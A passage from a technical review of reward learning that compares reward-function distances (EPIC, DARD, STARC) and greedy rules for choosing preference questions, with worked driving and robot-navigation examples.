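| Above .6 | B | .25 |

An estimate of .21 has an alignment of only .87 with the true weights but results in no loss, while an estimate of .61 has an alignment of .98 and results in a loss of .25. Within each row of the table, improving the estimate does not change the loss.

Each row describes an equivalence region, the set of all weight vectors for which the planner returns the same best trajectory. In *Bayesian Active Learning for Collaborative Task Specification Using Equivalence Regions* (2019), Wilde, Kulić and Smith have the robot keep a probability for each region, so its belief is a finite list instead of a distribution over a continuous space. Wilde and Alonso-Mora note that when a planner searches a finite set of trajectories, nearly every trajectory it returns is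 the best one for a whole set of weights.

The steps are consistent with the smooth bound because their height depends on how far the passenger's true value is from the boundary between drives. Drives B and C have the same cost at s = .6. If the planner switched to B, a passenger whose true value is .59 would lose only .025, and one whose true value is .5 would lose ten times as much. A small error is enough to change the first passenger's drive, but it takes a larger error to cause the second passenger's larger loss.

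### Comparing whole reward functions

Weight measures work only if the learned and true reward functions use the same features. If the learned reward is a neural network, its parameters have no true counterparts. The alternative is to compare the rewards the two functions assign. In this literature, a reward function usually assigns a number R(s, a, s′) to each transition, in which action a takes the system from state s to state s′. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. Its return is the expected sum of rewards, where a reward t steps ahead is multiplied by γᵗ, with γ below 1.

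In *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) wanted a distance between reward functions that does not require training a policy. A trained policy may behave badly because of the training rather than the reward, and it may behave well even when the reward is wrong. For example, suppose a user prefers state A to B and B to C, but the system has learned the order A, C, B. It correctly goes to A, but in a new environment where A is out of reach, it goes to C, the state the user likes least.

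Subtracting one reward function from the other would not work, because very different functions can favour the same behaviour. Rescaling the rewards does not change which behaviour is best, as was the case for weights. Neither does potential shaping, which assigns a number Φ(s), the potential, to each state and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for each transition. For a car, Φ could be the negative of the distance to the destination, so that the car gets a bonus for moving closer and is penalised for moving away. Over a whole trajectory nearly all these terms cancel, because each state's potential is added on arrival and subtracted on departure, leaving γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀) after T steps. The first term shrinks to zero as the trajectory goes on, and the second depends only on the starting state. Every policy's return therefore shifts by the same amount, so the best policy does not change.

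The distance that Gleave and colleagues propose, Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison or EPIC, removes both kinds of difference before it compares anything. It first replaces each reward function with a standard version:

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γE[R(s′, A, S′)] − E[R(s, A, S′)] − γE[R(S, A, S′)].

Here E is an average over states S and S′ and actions A drawn at random. The second term is the average reward for leaving s′, the third is the average reward for leaving s, and the last is the average over everything. If m is the average potential, shaping changes the four terms by amounts that add up to zero:

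γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ(γm − Φ(s′)) − (γm − Φ(s)) − γ(γm − m) = 0.

Two functions that differ only by shaping therefore have the same standard version. EPIC next computes the correlation ρ between the two standard versions over some set of transitions, which removes differences of scale. The distance is √((1 − ρ)/2), which is 0 for equivalent rewards, .71 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for opposite ones. A correlation is a cosine computed after subtracting the averages, so the EPIC distance is the square root of the earlier weight error, ½(1 − alignment), with rewards in place of weights.

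### Errors outside the data

The choice of transitions matters a lot. Gleave and colleagues tested EPIC in a maze where a moving point must get around a wall to reach a goal. They collected transitions from a policy that acts at random, an expert, and a mixture of the two. They then trained new policies on each reward function and scored those policies by the true reward.

| Reward function | Distance, random data | Distance, expert data | Distance, mixed data | True return of trained policy |
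|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | <.001 | <.001 | <.001 | −5.2 |
| Learned from reward labels | .036 | .034 | .026 | −5.5 |
| Learned from comparisons | .069 | .100 | .057 | −5.6 |
| Learned from demonstrations, states only | .572 | .520 | .404 | −27.3 |
| Learned from demonstrations, states and actions | .776 | .930 | .894 | −30.7 |
| Mirage | .017 | <.001 | .397 | −30.4 |

For the four learned functions, a low distance went with a high return, whichever data were used to compute the distance. Mirage is a function that Gleave and colleagues built to defeat the method. It equals the true reward everywhere except near one distant spot across the wall from the point's starting position, where it gives a higher reward than the goal does. The expert almost never goes there, so on expert data Mirage looks almost identical to the true reward, but a policy trained on it did about as badly as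 the worst in the table.

Low error on training data therefore does not guarantee low regret, and this applies to any learned reward. If one transition in a million in the data is a strange manoeuvre whose reward the learned function overestimates by 1,000, that mistake adds only 0.001 to the average error. But a planner that maximises the learned reward will perform the manoeuvre whenever it can. In *STARC*, Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) make the same objection to judging a reward function on a test set, because optimising the function changes which situations arise.

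Bounding the regret requires a condition on the data. Let e be the average absolute error, and suppose that neither the truly best policy nor the learned one makes any transition more than K times as often as it appears in the data. The learned function's estimate of either policy's return is then off by at most Ke/(1 − γ), so the regret is at most 2Ke/(1 − γ). In the example of the strange manoeuvre, K can be as high as a million, so the small average error does not guarantee low regret.

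Gleave and colleagues prove a bound of the same form for EPIC. Under the same condition on K, the regret is at most

16 K ‖R‖ × (EPIC distance) / (1 − γ),

where ‖R‖ is the overall size of the true reward. The regret must therefore go to zero as the distance does. The numbers are less encouraging. With nine states, four actions and data spread evenly over all transitions, K can be as high as 324. If γ is .99 and ‖R‖ is 1, the bound is 518,400 times the distance. With rewards between −1 and 1 no policy can lose more than 200, so the bound says nothing until the distance falls below about .0004. In practice the experiments are better evidence for EPIC than the theorem.

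### What DARD and STARC changed

EPIC draws S and S′ independently, so its averages include transitions that cannot happen, such as a car jumping across town in one step. A learned reward can take arbitrary values on these transitions because no data constrained it there. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues, 2022) proposes a distance called DARD, which uses a model of the environment to draw next states that could follow from the current ones. They report that DARD predicts the performance of trained policies significantly better than the baselines in simulated physical tasks.

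DARD only partly solves the problem. One of its averages still pairs states that may be unable to follow each other, and Skalse and colleagues construct a loop of three states in which two reward functions agree on every possible transition but have a positive DARD distance. They also note that DARD comes without a regret bound. *A General Framework for Reward Function Distances* criticises both EPIC and DARD as ad hoc, because they allow for only some of the changes that leave behaviour unaffected.

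In a random environment, two different reward functions can give every policy the same expected return. If a traffic light is red half the time whatever the car does, a reward of −2 for red and 0 for green has the same average as a reward of −1 for both. The STARC distances of Skalse and colleagues remove this kind of difference, as well as differences due to shaping. One version replaces the reward for each state and action with the average, over possible next states, of R − V(s) + γV(s′), where V is the expected return of some fixed policy from a given state. It then divides each function by its size and measures the distance between the results. The distance is 0 exactly when the two functions rank all policies in the same order.

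Skalse and colleagues prove upper and lower bounds on the true return a system can lose by moving from one policy to another that the learned reward rates at least as highly. The loss is at most a constant times the STARC distance times the difference in true return between the best and worst policies. For some such pair of policies, the loss is at least another constant times the same product. A small distance is therefore both sufficient and necessary for a small worst-case loss, and any other distance that satisfies both bounds can differ from STARC only by bounded factors. The constants depend on the environment, and the theorems do not guarantee that they are close to each other.

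Measuring the loss against the range differs from EPIC's bound, which uses the size of the reward. For drives D and E, a loss of 1 looks minor next to a cost of 30, but if those are the only two drives, the planner has picked the worse one. Skalse and colleagues prove that EPIC gives no bound on the loss relative to the range.

Gleave and colleagues showed that no distance can give a lower bound on regret in every environment. If the next state is random whatever the system does, all policies earn the same return, and even a completely wrong reward causes no regret. STARC avoids this problem by measuring distance relative to one environment, so a small STARC distance in one city does not guarantee low regret in another. EPIC's bound still holds when the dynamics change, provided the data cover the new transitions.

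STARC can also be understood geometrically, which connects it to the alignment metric. A policy makes each transition with some frequency, discounted for later steps. Its return is the sum of these frequencies multiplied by the rewards, just as the cost of a drive is the sum of its features multiplied by the weights. Every STARC distance is equivalent, up to bounded factors, to the angle between the two reward functions after removing the directions in which no two policies differ. The same correction works for the earlier example of redundant features. Energy use and travel time were always equal, so drives could differ only along the direction (1, 1). Projected onto that direction, the weights (.9, .1) and (.1, .9) both become (.5, .5), and their alignment rises from .22 to 1, matching the regret of 0.

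Skalse and colleagues compared the distances on 49,152 pairs of reward functions in small random environments. The correlation with regret was .78 for both EPIC and DARD and .86 for a STARC distance computed with the same norms. A different choice of norm raised the STARC correlation to .87. In larger environments the distances must be estimated from samples, and the estimates can be poor. For a simulated robot arm, the estimated distance between two equivalent rewards was .90, although the true distance was 0. The estimates still ranked the reward functions in the expected order, with the exact opposite of the true reward furthest away at 1.71.

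### From weak measures to strong ones

*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies a system that infers preferences by watching someone who is still discovering them, such as a viewer trying out different genres of film. It ranks error measures by how much the system must get right to score well. The weakest is the best-response distance, which is the regret added up over time. It requires only that the system identify the best option, or one nearly as good. The next is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares the choice probabilities that the learned and true rewards imply under the noisy choice model. Like the predictive measures, it also requires the system to get the relative appeal of inferior options right. The strongest are norms, such as the largest error in the reward of any option.

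A small error on a stronger measure guarantees a small error on the weaker ones. If every reward is off by at most ε, every log-probability is off by at most 2βε, where β is the rationality coefficient, so the divergence is also at most 2βε. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that the divergence in turn bounds the regret. Their bound scales with the square root of the divergence, so halving the bound requires cutting the divergence to about a quarter.

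The converse implications do not hold. Someone who always picks the same film may like it far more than the rest or may like all films equally. A system that copies the last choice has no regret in either case, but it cannot tell which is true. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if people are known only to make good choices in the long run, a system can guarantee low regret, but no method can guarantee a low divergence or norm. If people choose according to the noisy choice model and their own estimates improve over time, their occasional inferior choices reveal how much they like the other options, and a system can guarantee even a low norm. Asking people to compare two options, neither of which is the best, can provide the same information.

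Knowing only the best option is of little use if it becomes unavailable, so Abdel Sadek and colleagues want rewards that still produce good behaviour in a different environment. The stronger measures come closer to ensuring this, but a norm is meaningful only once the scale of the rewards is fixed. Skalse and colleagues point out that a reward function and its opposite can be arbitrarily close if all the rewards are tiny. A system that optimises the opposite function then has a tiny absolute regret, even though it picks the worst option every time.

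## How the selection rules choose the next question

At each step, the system scores the questions it could ask and asks the user the one with the highest score. A selection rule is the formula for that score. Volume removal and information gain score a question by how far its answer should narrow down the weights. Equivalence-region removal and maximum regret selection score it by how its answer could change the robot's behaviour. A rule published in 2024 lets the designer choose the measure of error.

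All these rules are greedy, meaning that they choose each question without considering the ones that will follow. *A Dynamic Programming Algorithm for Finding an Optimal Sequence of Informative Measurements* (2021) traces this approach to Lindley, who suggested in 1955 that an experimenter always perform the experiment expected to yield the most information. The paper adds that greedy choices can produce a poor sequence, since an early question that reveals little may make later ones much more informative.

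### Volume removal

Sadigh and colleagues built their method around volume removal. Until the system rescales its updated belief, the probabilities add up to less than 1, and the missing amount is the volume removed. It equals 1 − P(answer), where P(answer) is the probability that the system gave to the answer beforehand, averaged over its belief. The expected volume removed is therefore

1 − Σ P(answer)²,

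summed over the possible answers. If the predicted probabilities of two answers are p and 1 − p, this is 2p(1 − p), which has its maximum of .5 when p is .5. In the first example of drives A and B, with three candidate weight vectors, the average chance of picking B was 61%, so the expected volume removed was .47. The calculation requires only a sample of weight vectors from the belief and a choice model.

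Volume removal favours questions whose answers are hard to predict, even when they are hard to predict because they are meaningless. A passenger who watches the same drive twice picks each copy with probability ½, whatever the weights, so p is .5 and no query can score higher. Bıyık and colleagues prove that with K options the maximum score is 1 − 1/K, and that K copies of one trajectory reach it. They suggest that volume removal has worked in practice because the optimisation is hard and search methods get stuck at local optima, which may be more informative than the true optimum.

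A good question can at best tie with this useless one. Suppose half of the candidate weight vectors pick the first drive with 95% probability and the other half pick it with 5% probability. The average is again .5, and so is the expected volume removed. The published proof instead squares each candidate's probabilities before averaging them, in which case the useless question would score higher, .5 to .095. The formula that Bıyık and colleagues use for computation averages before squaring, which gives the tie.

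They also let users answer "about equal", which stops the identical pair from being optimal, but that pair still scores well. With their settings, a person who sees the same drive twice answers "about equal" 46% of the time and picks each copy 27% of the time, so the expected volume removed is .64. A query scores only .50 if half the candidates predict one answer with certainty and the other half predict the other with certainty.

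Volume removal does have a guarantee, because the expected volume removed by a given query can only fall as answers come in. This property is called adaptive submodularity, and *Bayesian Active Learning for Collaborative Task Specification Using Equivalence Regions* explains that it lets a greedy system achieve at least 1 − 1/e, or 63%, of what the best strategy could. But the volume is measured on the belief before rescaling, and *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020), the journal version of the work by Bıyık and colleagues, acknowledges that the guarantee therefore implies little about learning. For example, ten questions that each compare a drive with itself remove 99.9% of the volume, the most that ten two-way questions can remove, yet leave the rescaled belief unchanged.

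### Information gain

Information gain measures the belief after rescaling. Its unit is the bit, and the uncertainty of a set of probabilities is their entropy, H = −Σ p log₂ p. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, a 95/5 choice has .29 and a certain outcome has 0. The score of a query is the expected fall in the entropy of the belief:

information gain = H(w) − E[H(w | answer)].

In the first example, three equally likely weight vectors had an entropy of 1.58 bits. Comparing A and B would reduce the entropy to an average of 1.15 bits over the two possible answers, a gain of 0.43 bits.

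A second form of the score explains why the rule avoids pointless questions. By Bayes' theorem, p(w | answer)/p(w) equals P(answer | w)/P(answer). The information gain is the average logarithm of this ratio, and the right-hand version gives

information gain = H(answer) − E[H(answer | w)].

The first term is the system's uncertainty about what the person will answer. The second is the person's own uncertainty, averaged over the candidate weights. A query scores highest when the system cannot predict the answer but the person could give it easily, whatever their weights.

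The table shows both rules applied to a belief split evenly between two groups of candidates. The percentages are the chances of picking the first drive.

| Query | Group 1 | Group 2 | Expected volume removed | System's uncertainty | Person's uncertainty | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same drive twice | 50% | 50% | .50 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Clear to both groups | 95% | 5% | .50 | 1 | .29 | .71 |
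| Clear to group 1 only | 95% | 50% | .40 | .85 | .64 | .21 |

The third row shows a worse problem with volume removal than the tie does, because the method scores that row's informative query below one that provides no information.

If people never made mistakes, their uncertainty would always be zero, and both rules would pick the query whose two answers are closest to equally likely. The rules therefore differ only in how they treat noise, so information gain depends on the choice model. If passengers find a comparison confusing for reasons the model leaves out, the model will underestimate their uncertainty and the system will overrate the question. Bıyık and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and suggest fitting the model to each user.

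The computation is no harder than for volume removal, since both need the same answer probabilities. To speed up the search, Bıyık and colleagues generated 500,000 pairs of random trajectories in advance and scored every pair before each question. With a sample of 100 weight vectors, this requires computing 50 million probabilities per question.

### The guarantee for information gain, and when to stop

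In 2019, Bıyık and colleagues gave a guarantee for greedy information gain like the one for volume removal. They wrote that if the set of queries is finite and sampling errors are negligible, the greedy sequence is at least 1 − ε times as informative as the optimal one after log(1/ε) times as many questions. To be 95% as informative, it would need about three times as many. Their argument was that information gain is submodular, which means that a question adds less information, on average, once the system has answers to others.

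The journal version withdrew the claim a year later, on the grounds that information gain is submodular but not adaptive submodular. Ellis and colleagues, in 2024, likewise state that no guarantee is known. The difference matters because the system picks each question after hearing the previous answer. Suppose half of all passengers care only which lane the car uses, and the other half care only whether it takes the motorway or the coast road. Opinions within each half are evenly split, and passengers toss a coin when they don't care. Only three questions are available:

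- A question about lanes is worth .5 bits.
- A question about routes is also worth .5 bits.
- A question about speed happens to reveal which kind of passenger is in the car with 89% accuracy, and this too is worth .5 bits.

If the answer about speed points to a lane passenger, the lane question becomes worth 0.89 bits and the route question 0.11. If it points to a route passenger, these values swap. Averaged over both answers, the lane question is still worth 0.5 bits, so submodularity holds. But the system can ask whichever question is now worth 0.89 bits, for a total of 1.39. Starting with the lane question would have yielded only 1 bit from two questions. Nothing in the greedy rule favors starting with speed, and the rule would never choose that question first if it were slightly less accurate.

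The same example shows a gap in the stopping rule. Bıyık and colleagues subtract each query's cost from its information gain and stop when the best remaining score is negative. The cost could reflect answering time as well as the number of similar questions already asked. In their simulations, it is a constant, minus the largest feature difference, plus the second largest. This favours pairs that differ mainly in one feature, which may be easier to interpret. Whichever cost is used, the designer must decide how many bits a unit of the user's effort is worth.

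They prove that stopping at this point is optimal. The proof bounds the value of any series of questions by the sum of what each is worth now. This bound holds for a list fixed in advance but can fail when later questions depend on earlier answers. If each question in the example carries a penalty of .6 bits, all three are worth less than the penalty and the system stops at once. But asking about speed and then choosing the follow-up based on the answer would yield 1.39 bits for a total penalty of 1.2. The rule is therefore a sensible heuristic for a system that adapts its questions, but it can stop too early.

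*Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* also gives a proof that a system with access to demonstrations should use them before asking any questions. A demonstration provides the same information whenever it arrives, but using it first can help the system choose better-targeted questions. The argument is sound for a single question, but for a series it assumes without proof that greedy choices made with more information are never worse overall.

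Stronger results exist when answers contain no errors. Golovin, Krause and Ray (2010), in *Near-Optimal Bayesian Active Learning with Noisy Observations*, note that greedy information gain is then equivalent to generalised binary search, which asks the question expected to rule out candidates with the greatest total probability. On average, it needs at most ln(1/p) + 1 times as many questions as the best strategy, where p is the probability of the least likely candidate. For 1,000 equally likely candidates, this upper bound is about 7.9 times as many.

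When answers are noisy, it matters a great deal whether repeating a question helps. *Adaptive Submodularity* (2010) reports a guarantee for binary search when each repetition has an independent error. It notes that in some applications the error is persistent, so the same question always gets the same wrong answer. A passenger who remembers the first answer and sticks to it would be an example. The known guarantees for persistent noise apply to other algorithms.

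### Questions that cannot change the behaviour

Even a perfectly informative question may waste the passenger's time. Take drives A, B and C again, with s as the weight on closeness, and suppose s is equally likely to be .3, .5 or .8. Drive C is best for the first two values, and B is best for the third. The table shows which drive a passenger with each value of s would pick if they answered without error.

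| Comparison | s = .3 | s = .5 | s = .8 | Information gain | Is the best drive then known? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A or B | A | B | B | .918 bits | Only if the answer is A |
| B or C | C | C | B | .918 bits | Always |
| A or C | C | C | C | 0 | No |

The first two comparisons each separate one candidate from the other two, so information gain ranks these comparisons equally. But the first mostly separates .3 from .5, two passengers who want the same drive. The car can stop asking questions after the second comparison, even though it may not have determined which of these two passengers it is carrying.

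With more candidates, the waste can be far greater. In a case equivalent to one described by Golovin and colleagues, there are 1,000 equally likely candidates, 999 of which lead to the same behaviour, and each available question asks whether one particular candidate is the true one. A single question about the remaining candidate settles the behaviour. Binary search gives every question the same score, so it needs about 500 questions if it asks them in an unlucky order.

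One remedy is to compute the information gain over behaviours instead of weights. This would favour comparing B and C, which yields .918 bits about the best drive, over comparing A and B, which yields .25. But Golovin and colleagues show that this rule can also require many times more questions than the best strategy, because two questions may reveal nothing about the behaviour separately but determine it together, and a greedy rule would select neither.

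Their own algorithm links every pair of candidates that lead to different behaviour and gives each link a weight equal to the product of the two candidates' probabilities. An answer cuts a link if it rules out either candidate, and the algorithm chooses the question expected to cut the most weight. This objective is adaptive submodular, and the expected number of questions is at most (2 ln(1/p) + 1) times the minimum.

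### Equivalence-region removal

The rule in *Bayesian Active Learning for Collaborative Task Specification Using Equivalence Regions* scores a query by its effect on equivalence regions, which are sets of weights that share a single best trajectory. Each comparison divides the weights with a line. If a region lies wholly on one side of the line, the system multiplies its probability by the user's assumed accuracy, say .9, when the answer agrees with that side and by .1 when it does not. If the line cuts through the region, the answer is uninformative about it and the system multiplies by ½. The rule picks the query expected to reduce the sum of these unscaled probabilities the most.

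This rule is volume removal with regions in place of weights, and it has a similar flaw. Suppose the regions of A, B and C are equally likely. The line between A and B is at s = .4, which cuts through C's region, so comparing A with B gives no information about C. The rule still halves C's probability, and that reduction raises the comparison's score. It scores this comparison .50 and the comparison of B with C .46. Information gain over the regions would reverse the order, with .35 bits for A and B and .48 bits for B and C.

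The paper proves that the method eventually finds the right region with probability 1 as long as the user answers correctly more than half the time, even if the system does not know the user's exact accuracy. The proof does not show how quickly this happens, and the paper notes that progress is slow when most of the dividing lines cut through the true region. The 63% guarantee applies only if the system can choose both paths in a query. It does not cover the published algorithm, which always includes the current best path so that the robot can keep working while it learns.

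Listing all the regions is also intractable. On a road network where the user has a separate weight for every road, each route is the best for some weights. Counting regions then means counting routes, which is #P-hard, so no efficient method is known. In practice, the system samples weights, plans a path for each, and uses only the regions it finds this way.

### Minimax regret, an older approach

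Regions show whether two weight vectors lead to different behaviour, but not how much the difference matters. Earlier work on preference elicitation, or how to question people about what they want, had already used regret to measure this. In *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (2012, first presented in 2009), Regan and Boutilier start from the set of rewards that are still possible. They define a policy's maximum regret as the most it could lose, compared with the best policy, under any reward in the set, and they choose the policy with the smallest maximum regret. They credit this criterion to Savage, who suggested it in the 1950s without endorsing it. Their heuristics for choosing queries come from work on one-off decisions that Boutilier and others published in 2006.

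The table below applies the criterion to the three drives and the three values of s. Each entry is the extra cost over the passenger's best drive.

| Drive | s = .3 | s = .5 | s = .8 | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | .25 | .75 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| B | .75 | .25 | 0 | .75 |
| C | 0 | 0 | .50 | .50 |

Drive C is the minimax choice, with a maximum regret of .50. If the true s is one of the three, no other drive could be better than C by more than .50. Neither volume removal nor information gain provides such a bound on the loss.

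Each question in this work asks whether the reward for taking some action in some state is at least b, the midpoint of the range still possible. Regan and Boutilier compare two ways of picking the state and action. The first picks the pair with the widest range. The second, which they call the current solution strategy, multiplies each width by how often the minimax policy, or the rival policy that gives it the most regret, takes that action in that state, and picks the pair with the largest result. This weighting rules out rewards that neither policy collects, which cannot affect the maximum regret however uncertain they are.

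In 20 random problems with 50 unknown rewards each, the second strategy reduced the maximum regret to zero after fewer than 100 questions on average. The total width of the ranges was then still 67.8% of its initial value. Picking the widest range left only 15.6% but reduced regret more slowly, so ranking the strategies by weight error would have put the worse one first. In a problem of allocating computing resources among servers, regret fell almost to zero after the second strategy had asked about roughly 12% of the 900 combinations of state and action.

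Computing the certificate exactly requires mixed-integer programs that become impractical beyond small problems, although an approximation kept the average error well under 10%. The method also assumes every answer is correct, so one wrong answer can permanently exclude the true reward. Regan and Boutilier leave noisy answers to future work.

### Maximum regret selection

Wilde and colleagues take the notion of regret from research on shortest paths with uncertain costs, and apply it to noisy comparisons of trajectories. Let P and Q be the best paths under weights w_P and w_Q. The regret of planning with w_P when w_Q is true is

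r(w_P, w_Q) = c(P, w_Q) / c(Q, w_Q).

Because either vector could be the true one, the rule adds the regret in both directions. It then weights the sum by the belief in each vector, so that it ignores pairs that are costly to confuse but implausible:

score = p(w_P) × p(w_Q) × [r(w_P, w_Q) + r(w_Q, w_P)].

With a user who makes no mistakes, the beliefs could be replaced by the requirement that both vectors fit all the answers so far. Even then, finding the highest score is a non-convex problem that is generally hard to solve. The algorithm therefore works with a sample:

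1. Start with an empty record of answers.
2. Draw a sample of weight vectors uniformly from within their bounds.
3. Score every pair of vectors in the sample and take the highest-scoring pair.
4. Plan the best path for each of the two vectors.
5. Show both paths to the user and ask which is better.
6. Add the answer to the record, with the preferred path first, and update the belief.
7. Repeat steps 3 to 6 until the budget of questions runs out.
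8. Average the weights over the belief and return the best path for that average.

The published pseudocode swaps the two cases in step 6 relative to the paper's own convention, so a robot running a literal copy would learn the opposite of what the user wants. In step 8, the best path for the average weights is also the path with the lowest average cost under the belief, because costs are linear in the weights. The paper does not mention this useful property.

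In the example with equally likely values of s, the sum of the two ratios is 2.25 for the pair (.3, .8), 2.20 for (.5, .8) and 2 for (.3, .5). The rule therefore picks the first pair and shows the passenger drives C and B, the only comparison that can identify the best drive in one question. Such a question also tends to be easy to answer, because each path is clearly worse under the other's weights. This ease is a by-product, since the rule never computes the person's uncertainty, and a passenger whose s is .6 would find B and C equally good.

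The score of 2 for the pair (.3, .5) shows a defect in the formula. Both vectors have the same best drive, so confusing them would do no harm, but the formula still adds a ratio of 1 in each direction. If the beliefs were .45, .45 and .10, this pair would score .41 and the pair (.3, .8) only .10. As written, the rule would then show the passenger drive C twice, a pointless query that volume removal also permits. Setting the regret of identical paths to zero fixes this. Wilde and colleagues do so in their driving experiments, where the behaviour has a reward, by defining regret as 1 minus the ratio.

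Ellis and colleagues avoid the problem by restating the rule with differences in reward. In terms of costs, the sum of the two regrets is then

(w_P − w_Q) · (φ(Q) − φ(P)),

which is exactly the quantity that bounds the regret when the features have limits. It is large when the two weight vectors differ a lot and their best paths differ a lot in the same respect. For s = .3 and s = .8 it is .75 + .50 = 1.25. Differences also free the rule from the arbitrary zero point of the costs, though not from the scale of the weights.

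Wilde and colleagues call maximum regret selection a heuristic, and no theorem limits how far it can fall short of the best strategy. It also depends on a planner. In their driving experiments, they planned paths for 200 weight vectors, which gives 40,000 pairs. The general-purpose optimiser they used as a planner sometimes returned a suboptimal path, so they compared each result with a table of sampled paths and kept the path with the lowest cost. Without such a check, a planning failure could look like a large regret and lead to questions that are irrelevant to what the user wants.

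### Letting the designer choose the measure

A designer may care about something other than the single best trajectory, such as ranking all trajectories correctly or predicting what people will choose. Ellis and colleagues therefore let the designer supply any function f(w, w′) that measures how well two reward functions agree. Ideally, the system would ask the question that most improves agreement with the true reward. It doesn't know the true reward, so it draws two weight vectors from its belief and treats one as the truth and the other as the estimate. The rule picks the query that maximises

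E[f(w, w′)],

averaged over the possible answers and over independent draws of w and w′ from the belief after each answer.

Computed directly, this would require a new sample for every possible answer to every candidate query. Bayes' theorem avoids that. The belief in w after an answer is p(w) P(answer | w) / P(answer), and two draws bring in two such factors. Multiplying by the chance of the answer cancels one P(answer), which leaves

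Σ E[P(answer | w) P(answer | w′) f(w, w′)] / P(answer),

with the sum over answers and the average over the current belief. One sample is enough for all the queries in a round.

For the three values of s, let f be 1 if two vectors have the same best drive and 0 otherwise. Before any question, two vectors drawn at random have the same best drive with probability .56. Comparing A and B raises this probability to .67 on average, and comparing B and C raises it to 1, so the rule selects the comparison of B and C. If f were 1 only for identical weights, the two comparisons would tie at .67, as they tie under information gain.

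Information gain is the special case in which f is log p(w | answers), the logarithm of the belief in w after the new answer. The average of f over that belief is Σ p log p, which is the entropy with its sign reversed, so maximising the expected value means minimising the expected entropy. Since the entropy before the question is the same for every query, this is the same as maximising information gain. The reduction is somewhat formal. This f ignores w′ and changes with the data, so it does not measure agreement between two reward functions. Ellis and colleagues acknowledge that they slightly abuse the notation.

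The three proper measures tested are the two-way log-likelihood, the EPIC distance with its sign reversed, and ρ-projection, which converts each reward function into choice probabilities over a set of test trajectories and compares the probabilities. A robot can then ask its questions about one setting and judge agreement in another. For example, it can ask about simulated trajectories and judge agreement on trajectories of the real robot.

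If the expected agreement is adaptive submodular and never falls as answers come in, the greedy rule achieves at least 1 − 1/e of the best possible improvement. (The paper prints 1 − 1/ε.) Ellis and colleagues do not show that any of their three measures meets this condition, and they note that the usual scores in this field do not meet it. Agreement between draws is also only a proxy for agreement with the truth, because if the choice model is wrong, the belief may settle on the wrong weights and the draws will still agree perfectly.

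### Samples, planners and test sets

Every rule here that handles noisy answers needs a choice model and a sample of weights or regions. The table lists what else each one needs.

| Rule | Queries it compares | Further requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Volume removal | Any pairs of trajectories | None |
| Information gain | Any pairs of trajectories | None, or a cost for each query if it is to decide when to stop |
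| Equivalence-region removal | Pairs of best trajectories | A planner |
| Maximum regret selection | Pairs of best trajectories | A planner, and a fixed scale or zero for the costs |
| Generalised rule | Any pairs of trajectories | A measure of agreement, and usually a test set |

The need to generate trajectories limits the advantage of being free to use any pair. When Wilde and colleagues tried information gain with random paths on a robot navigation task, it performed very poorly, so they gave it the same precomputed best paths as their own rule. In the driving task, replacing random paths with precomputed best paths made no difference.

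## Simulations testing which error predicts behaviour

Wilde and Alonso-Mora prove that both kinds of measure can fail badly in some tasks, but their theorems don't establish how often the measures fail in ordinary ones. Finding out requires knowing the user's true weights, so researchers simulate the users. They can use real participants instead only by telling them what to want. In the CRED study, for example, Tung and colleagues instructed participants to keep a delivery robot off asphalt roads.

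A simulation can also test the measures separately from the learning method. The researcher takes one random weight vector as the truth and another as the estimate, without asking any questions, and computes every measure for thousands of such pairs in several tasks. This shows whether an error measured in one task predicts the loss in another. However, random estimates may not resemble those a learner would produce. Simulated users' preferences also fit the listed features exactly, which may not be true of real people's preferences.

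### Many weights, few paths

In their paper on maximum regret, Wilde and colleagues started with a driving scene in which a car shares a three-lane road with another vehicle. They described each path by its heading, lane keeping, speed and distance to the other vehicle. They then drew 3,000 random weight vectors and computed the weight error and path error of each. The weight errors were spread evenly over their range, but the path errors clustered at a few values, even though the car could choose from a continuous range of actions.

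Regret that changes in steps would produce this pattern, but the planner may have exaggerated it. In their driving experiments, Wilde and colleagues used a table of sampled paths to correct their optimiser's mistakes, so two weight vectors with slightly different best paths could receive the same path from the table. If the test with 3,000 vectors also used this planner, some of the clustering probably comes from the table rather than the driving problem. Repeating the test with a more reliable planner would show whether it does.

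### From one driving scene to another

Wilde and colleagues then tested which error predicts behaviour in a new scene. They used the original scene for training and made five test scenes by changing the initial state of the other vehicle. They generated 40 random users and 200 estimates of each user's weights. They planned a path for every estimate and compared each estimate's errors in training with its path error in the test scenes.

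The training path error had a Pearson correlation of .92 with the test path error, while the weight error had a correlation of .28. A Pearson correlation is 1 when the points lie on a rising straight line and 0 when there is no linear relationship. Its square is the share of the variation that a straight line accounts for, so the training path error accounted for 85% of the variation in the test path error and the weight error for 8%.

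Estimates with a weight error of .01 or less produced the best path in every test scene. Test errors varied widely among estimates with larger weight errors, and some were zero. The .01 threshold is specific to the driving problem, because it corresponds to an alignment of .98, which caused losses in the Dubins navigation example.

A second version of the driving problem added features such as distance travelled, sideways movement and acceleration. The correlation fell to .80 for the path error and was almost unchanged, at .27, for the weight error. The path error was still a much better predictor, but the share of the variation it explained fell from 85% to 64%.

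### Features that belong to places

In the third problem, neither error predicted behaviour. A mobile robot travels through a building or site where the user has marked 18 areas as desirable or undesirable for robot traffic. One feature per area measures the length of the path inside it, and a nineteenth measures travel time. The training and test tasks have different start and goal locations.

Wilde and colleagues attribute the result to local features, which describe whether the robot visits a particular place. The navigation problem has such features, so a trip across the north of the site gives no information about how much the user minds traffic in the south. In the driving problem, by contrast, lane keeping affects the cost in every scene.

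A smaller example shows the effect on each measure. Suppose four areas have true costs of 1, 3, 1 and 3 per metre. The training trip crosses one metre of area 1 or area 2, and the test trip crosses one metre of area 3 or area 4. A learner may swap the costs within either pair.

| Learned weights | Weight error | Training path error | Test path error |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 3, 1, 3) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
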